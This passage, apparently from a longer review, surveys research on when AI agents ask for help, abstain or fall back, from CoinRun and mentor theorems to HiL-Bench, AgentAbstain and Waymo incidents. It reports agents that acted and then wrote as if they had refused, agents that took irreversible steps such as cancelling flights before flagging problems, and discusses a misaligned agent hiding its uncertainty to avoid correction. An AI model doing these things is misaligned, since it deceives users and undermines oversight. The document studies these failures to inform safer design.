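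*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen et al., 2024) tests whether asking for help reduces this problem. A mentor is a human or system that the agent can ask what to do. Here it was a second agent, trained on levels where the coin's position varied. The researchers ran the first agent on 1,000 such levels and let it ask the mentor what to do next whenever a measure of uncertainty crossed a threshold. They compared different uncertainty measures at the same rate of asking.

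Asking for help raised the agent's reward, even when it asked rarely. The researchers tried five measures based on the agent's action probabilities, including the maximum softmax probability, and found no significant difference between them. But the agent seldom asked when it got to the coin, and mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin and the level had not ended.

An anomaly detector trained on scenes from the normal game did somewhat better, especially when it used the agent's internal features. But an agent that asked at random moments did about as well as the one with the detector, and clearly better than agents that relied on their action probabilities. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random questions worked because many came early in the level, when the mentor could still guide the agent to the coin.

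The agent's internal features also seem to contain no information about the coin. To test this, the researchers trained two controllers on the altered levels to decide when to ask. One saw the screen and asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other saw only the agent's internal features and asked on 6.1% of steps when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was. Both controllers did far better than any of the practical methods, so there is a lot of room for improvement, but a developer would rarely have the new environment to train on.

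The result resembles the earlier image classifier, whose features for dogs overlapped with those for cats. It also shows a gap in the cost rule. The agent may be quite sure how to reach the wall, but its action probabilities do not measure whether the wall is the right goal.

### Learning from a mentor when errors are permanent

In CoinRun, an agent that fails a level misses one reward and starts afresh on the next level. Many learning algorithms depend on such second chances because they learn by trying everything. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a "Heaven or Hell" problem to show the danger of this approach when mistakes are permanent. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, but the agent doesn't know which is which. No algorithm can guarantee a good result without further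 information, which a mentor can provide.

In Plaut and colleagues' model, an agent starts with no knowledge of its environment and cannot reset it. At each step it may ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in that situation. Regret is the mentor's expected total reward from the same starting point minus the agent's. They prove that there is an algorithm for which both regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than the number of steps. Over a long enough period, the agent's average performance therefore approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks approaches zero.

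The agent chooses an action and then finds the most similar past situation in which the mentor recommended that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks the mentor and follows the advice. Otherwise it acts by itself. It also asks at random from time to time to keep learning.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

- Advice for one situation must remain nearly as good in similar ones. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray should usually call for the same decision.
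- The agent must observe its situation fully.
- The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn.
- The agent must measure the distance between situations perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect OOD detector.

The mentor does not have to be optimal, but if the mentor is flawed, the theorem guarantees only that the agent will do about as well as that mentor.

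CoinRun shows how much the last assumption matters. If an agent measures distance with features that leave out the coin, a level with the coin in a new place can look familiar, and the agent will not ask. Another problem is the number of questions, which grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, a million steps would take about 32,000 questions with one dimension and about 530,000 with ten. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with existing data could greatly reduce the number of questions.

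### Do language models ask for missing information?

A language model can phrase a question, but it first has to notice that it needs to ask. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. Annotators put three to five "blockers" in each task by removing information, making it ambiguous or adding a contradiction. In one task, the model must find the number of "quick pit stops", but "quick" is not defined. The model can question a simulated human, which supplies the missing information only if the question is about a blocker.

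Many blockers become visible only after work begins. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the blockers when it could explore the database, but 11% when it could see only the task description.

The benchmark's score for asking, Ask-F1, combines precision (the share of questions that target a blocker) with recall (the share of blockers that the model resolves by asking):

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

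A model that asks 50 questions and resolves four of five blockers has 80% recall but 8% precision, which gives it an Ask-F1 of 14.5%. The benchmark also measures Pass@3, the share of tasks a model solves in at least one of three attempts.

With full information, four leading models solved 86–91% of the database tasks. When they had to decide whether to ask, the best model solved 39%. On the software tasks, the best score fell from 85% to 9%. The GPT models rarely asked, while Gemini often asked overly broad questions. In 45% of one class of Claude's failures, Claude recognized in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

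Scores have risen a lot since then. On December 5, 2026, the top three models on the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* were Muse Wonder 1.0 with 79.67, Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.33 and Grok 4.7 with 76.00. These scores are almost certainly Pass@3 rather than Ask-F1, because they correspond to 239, 232 and 228 tasks out of 300, and because GPT-5.3 Codex scores 4.33, far below its Ask-F1 of 22–33%.

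Some of the older models also have new scores. The April column below averages each model's database and software results.

| Model | Pass@3, April 2026 | Pass@3, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9% | 10% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 4% | 4% |

Scale Labs does not explain why two of the models gained about 15 points, so comparing the April scores with the newest ones would exaggerate progress. But within the December table, Claude Fable 5.2 solves twice as many tasks as Claude Opus 4.6. Some of that improvement may be specific to this benchmark, because two thirds of the tasks are public. The ranking also does not show how many questions the models needed.

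Training can improve this skill. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench*, gave a model with 32 billion parameters a small reward for each useful question, a smaller penalty for each useless one, and a final reward for the share of blockers it found. The model's Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks. Training on one kind of task also helped with the other.

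Instructing a system to ask can also help, but the effect varies between agents. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) found that strong instructions to ask raised the success rate of the coding agent Codex from 7% to 53%, while Claude Code's rose only from 3% to 15% at best.

HiL-Bench tests how models handle missing or contradictory information, which can occur in familiar inputs as well as out-of-distribution ones. For example, the phrase "quick pit stops" would need a definition even if the training data contained thousands of similar requests. An unfamiliar input can also be completely specified, and a model can misread it without detecting anything to ask about. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model will ask for help when distribution shift has made it confidently wrong.

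### Which question, and when?

The 2016 worry that a system may not know what to ask still applies to planning. *From Questions to Decisions* (Zhou, 2026) built 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, and withheld some facts that would change the best plan and others that would not. Four leading models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of those that did not, so their questions only slightly favored the facts that mattered.

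Zhou also found that after an incorrect plan, replies from 19 human participants left out the correcting fact 43% of the time, compared with 7% for a standard simulated user. If 43% of replies in the opening example leave the system with its original guess, and the rest are right 95% of the time, the system should ask only when its own guess is less than about 77% likely to be right, instead of 85%. Tests with ideal simulated humans, including HiL-Bench, therefore probably overstate the value of asking.

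The value of a reply also depends on when it arrives. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave agents the missing information at fixed points during a task. On one set of tool-use tasks, agents with an unclear goal succeeded 40% of the time without clarification. Clarification a tenth of the way through raised this to 78%, but by 70% of the way through it no longer helped. Clarification about which data to use stayed somewhat useful until about halfway. In office tasks where agents chose when to ask, Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, when they asked at all, first did so 43% and 50% of the way through on average, and like the CoinRun agent, they tended to ask about the goal too late.

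A system can ask early without asking often. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) scored the burden on users as 1 point for each question, plus up to 2 more if it was hard to read or not worth asking. For example, a model can avoid asking a customer to confirm their only order, but only the customer can approve a replacement. In customer-service tasks, limiting eight models to between one and three questions cut this burden by 36–73% and kept 86–94% of the reward they earned with unlimited questions. How often a model asked did not predict how much it gained from asking.

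### Would a misaligned agent ask?

All of these methods assume that the agent does not hide its uncertainty. An agent with goals its developers did not intend might report high confidence and avoid asking, because a human could stop it or correct its goals. Benjamin Plaut, who worked on both the CoinRun study and the mentor theorem, accepts that a misaligned agent would probably do this, but he intends asking for help as part of the training that aligns an agent, not as a way to catch misaligned agents after deployment. If training leaves the agent uncertain about its true objective, it has a reason to ask, because the answer helps it pursue that objective.

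The reply answers the objection to asking as a training method. The HiL-Bench experiment shows that training can make a model ask better questions, but not that it can produce the uncertainty about goals that Plaut has in mind. A model could learn to ask because training rewards questions, then stop when it predicts no reward. Developers therefore can't treat the absence of questions as evidence that an agent is aligned, and they need a way to check its behaviour that doesn't depend on its reports of doubt.

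## What should a system do while it waits for help, or when none can come?

Withholding an answer usually changes nothing in the world, but a drone in the air or a car in traffic has no such neutral option, because hovering and braking also have consequences. An agent that detects that its usual behaviour may be unreliable can stop or switch to a fallback policy, a simple behaviour that its designers assume is safe, such as landing or pulling over. It can also continue with only the steps it can undo, or gather more information.

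### The price of waiting

Suppose that acting gains 1 if all goes well but loses 100 with probability q, and that waiting costs 0.5. Acting then has an expected value of (1 − q) − 100q, or 1 − 101q. Acting is better than waiting only if 1 − 101q > −0.5, which means

q < 1.5/101, or about 1.5%.

Like Chow's rule, this gives a confidence threshold, but the large possible loss raises it to 98.5%. An operator can rarely show that an agent meets this threshold. It would take about 200 trials in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that q is below 1.5%, and trials under familiar conditions are weak evidence about unfamiliar ones.

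The threshold changes a lot with the circumstances:

| Circumstances | Acting is better when q is below |
|---|---|
| A bad action loses 100, waiting costs 0.5 | 1.5% |
| The same, but waiting also has a 2% chance of losing 100 | 3.5% |
| The same as the first row, but help is slow and waiting costs 15 | 16% |
| The same as the first row, but the agent can undo a bad action, so it loses only 5 | 25% |

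An agent that can undo its mistakes can act on much weaker evidence, so it should take reversible steps first. For example, an agent that rebooks flights should find a new seat before it cancels the old one.

Gathering information can be better than either acting or waiting. Suppose the agent can run a check that always reveals whether the action would be harmful, and that it waits if so. If running the check incurs a loss of 0.1, then with the numbers in the first row, checking is the best choice for any q between about 0.1% and 93%. If the check misses a fifth of the harmful cases, the upper limit drops to about 6.5%. Distribution shift can cause such misses, especially if the check relies on the same sensors or learned features as the original decision.

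### Detectors and fallback controllers

Robots often combine a monitor with a fallback controller that takes over when the monitor raises an alarm. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) argues that designers should consider the competence of the whole robot, not just the accuracy of one model.

The main example is a delivery drone whose vision system fails to detect kinds of objects missing from its training data. If it misses an unfamiliar breed of bird far away, the error is probably harmless. If it misses a nearby tree at high speed, the drone may have no time to avoid it. So a good monitor has to predict which errors will affect the flight. This is harder than recognizing strange images or even wrong predictions.

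The fallback can also be dangerous. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a drone with an unreliable object detector should land or continue in a degraded state, but a drone with limited sensing might land on a busy road. Landing safely may require another source of information, such as a sensor that still works. The researchers say that certifying a monitor and its fallbacks together is a broadly understudied problem for systems as complex as this drone. They also suggest that robots try to avoid needing a fallback. For example, a drone can avoid aggressive manoeuvres where it has little data, so that errors in its model of its own motion do less harm.

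A fallback also has to start in time. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared 15 detectors on six simulated tasks, including walking robots and a lunar lander. When its threshold was set to catch 95% of abnormal time steps, the best detector also flagged 12.8% of normal ones. It averages its score over 20 steps, which makes it more accurate but delays the alarm.

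Developers have to plan these responses before deployment. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) explains that a safety case applies only within a system's operational design domain, the conditions its developers designed it for. Outside that domain, nobody can assume that the safety guarantees hold, including any about the fallback.

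### Learning when to act without a mentor

The mentor theorem in the previous section shows how an agent can avoid permanent mistakes by asking for help. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has nobody to ask but can always abstain safely.

At each step, the agent receives an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a policy it already has. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, and an agent that abstains doesn't learn what committing would have earned. The policy works well at one reference point, and an input's distance from that point measures how far out of distribution it is. The reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, so similar inputs have similar outcomes. Regret here is how much less the agent earns than it would by making the better choice at every step, not how much less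 it earns than a mentor.

Liaw and Plaut first prove that caution is necessary. If very distant inputs are common enough to make the average distance infinite, an agent that always commits on the first step can have infinite expected regret.

They also prove that caution is sometimes not enough. Suppose the agent faces T inputs, all at distance T from the reference point. In one world, each commitment earns 1. In another, each earns 1 − LT, which is a large loss when T is large. The agent can't tell which world it is in until it commits. Committing even once in the bad world loses LT − 1, while never committing in the good world gives up T. No algorithm can therefore keep its expected regret small compared with T in both worlds.

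When most inputs are closer, the agent can learn. The researchers' algorithm always abstains beyond a distance of ln T, which is about 14 for a million steps. Inside that region, it divides the inputs into small cells and commits in each one until the results show that committing there is harmful. It therefore makes mistakes, but each costs at most about 14L. Leaving out constants, expected regret is at most

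T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(distance ≥ ln T),

where n is again the number of dimensions. For any fixed distribution of inputs, this grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per step approaches zero.

The guarantee may take a very long time to become useful. An agent that always abstains has a regret of at most T, so the bound is only useful once it falls below T. With every constant set to 1, the first term alone would take about 25 million steps to do so in one dimension, and in ten dimensions the number of steps would have nearly 400 digits. The algorithm may do much better than this bound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

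The theorem also assumes that inputs arrive independently from a fixed distribution, and that the agent knows the number of steps, the amount of noise in the rewards, and L. As in the mentor theorem, the agent must be able to measure how unfamiliar an input is. Perhaps the strongest assumption is that abstaining is always safe. The drone example shows why a physical system may have no safe way to abstain.

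### Do language-model agents stop in time?

Many software agents can stop safely, at least before they have changed anything. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested whether telling an agent to quit makes it safer. Twelve language models were given 144 tasks involving simulated tools such as bank accounts, medical records and smart locks. The instructions were well-meant but left out important details. In one, a user asks the agent to grant delivery access to Alice Smith, but it is unclear which person the user means.

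The researchers compared three prompts. The standard prompt did not mention quitting, and the second allowed the agent to quit at any time. The third required the agent to quit if it could not rule out negative consequences, needed more information about the task or the situation, or lacked the knowledge to judge the risk. Another language model scored each run for safety and helpfulness, each from 0 to 3.

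Compared with the standard prompt, the strict prompt raised the average safety score by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Mere permission to quit raised safety by 0.17. The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Safety, standard prompt | Safety, strict prompt | Change in helpfulness | Tasks quit under strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | −0.02 | 72% |
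| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | −0.31 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | −0.06 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | +0.03 | 0% |

Helpfulness fell only slightly, partly because it was already low. The average helpfulness score under the standard prompt was about 1.0 out of 3, so quitting probably ended many tasks that were already going badly. The benchmark also consisted entirely of risky, underspecified tasks, so it doesn't measure how often the strict prompt would make an agent quit an ordinary task that it could have completed safely.

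*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one version of each pair, and in the other a single change means it should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. On average, models were right 80.6% of the time when they should act but only 59.1% when they should not. They abstained correctly slightly less often on tasks that called for changing something (58.5%) than on tasks that called only for a report (61.8%). Under the cost rule, an agent should be much more cautious when it can't undo an action.

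Some agents flagged the problem only after doing damage. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs in which a model should have abstained, it took the action and then wrote as if it had refused, so a user who read only the final message would not know about the action.

Like the reasoning models on AbstentionBench, the agents often had the information they needed. Some problems appeared only while the agent was working, for example when a tool failed or two records disagreed. In 74% of failures on such tasks, the problem had already appeared in a tool's output, and the agent continued anyway.

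Most of these problems, like those in HiL-Bench, are not out-of-distribution inputs, so Liu and colleagues mainly test whether agents hold back when they have a clear reason to. The newest models they cover include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Current models may do better, but progress has been uneven. Newer Claude and Gemini models abstained correctly more often than their predecessors, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at acting and worse at abstaining.

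Developers can also enforce the pause outside the model. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a checkpoint that blocks a tool call until the conditions for that action are met. If a request to "give Sarah a bonus" doesn't specify the amount, the agent must ask for it. If the agent can't confirm that an earlier step worked, it makes one limited check and then either continues or hands the task to a person. An action with serious consequences requires explicit approval.

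In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios and seven model families, the checkpoint blocked 87.5–91% of hazardous actions, and usability on authorized tasks was 75–92%. Because the checkpoint does not depend on the model's confidence, it has an advantage under distribution shift. However, it can enforce only the conditions its designers thought to include.

### When stopping is not safe

Stopping to wait for help isn't always harmless. On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote human to confirm the safest choice. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a backlog of requests delayed some replies, which added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.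 Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

These cars had encountered dark traffic lights before, and Waymo reports that asking for confirmation had worked in smaller power cuts. This time, many more cars asked at once. Suppose that remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and a power cut raises demand to 30. After an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one takes half an hour to answer. If each minute of waiting counts as a loss of 0.5, the wait is now a loss of 15, and the threshold for acting alone rises from 1.5% to about 16%, as in the table above. A fixed rule for when to ask can therefore work badly across a fleet even if it works well for a single car.

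Stopped cars can also trap each other. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society published a comment noting that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately.

Waymo eventually paused its service in the area and directed its cars to pull over and park, a better fallback than stopping in a traffic lane. It then began giving the cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross dark intersections more decisively. This information should help a car estimate q in the cost rule on its own, so it has less need to wait for an answer.

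Help can also be wrong. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The National Transportation Safety Board found that an agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were still extended, though there was no crash. Waymo had recalled its cars the month before because some that had stopped for a school bus set off again while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, the company had designed the cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses.

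In this case, the car had already taken the safe action, and the human's answer led it to do something dangerous. A stricter rule could let a car leave a safe stop only if the answer agrees with the car's sensors. But that rule would keep more cars stopped when the sensors are wrong or uncertain, which could worsen the gridlock during a power cut.

Some failures happen even though the car detects the hazard. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars on faster roads that could detect a possibly impassable flooded lane and slow down, but not stop. A test of the detector alone would miss this failure.

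According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), seven Waymo cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18, 2026. They had failed to recognize the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software to slow down in possible construction zones, and expanded remote assistance for cars that entered one. It began to resume freeway driving on June 25.

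The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9, with no collisions or injuries. The last three followed another software update meant to reduce such incidents, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). California banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. On November 19, it filed one recall over closed lanes and another over intersections where people direct traffic by hand, because cars had failed to stay stopped for police signals.

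Taking the whole fleet off freeways is also a fallback policy, but people rather than the cars decide when to use it. It avoids the danger of stopping in fast traffic, and it does not require each car to recognize that a situation is unfamiliar. But it comes late. In both May and November, the restrictions followed incidents in which cars had already driven into closed lanes.
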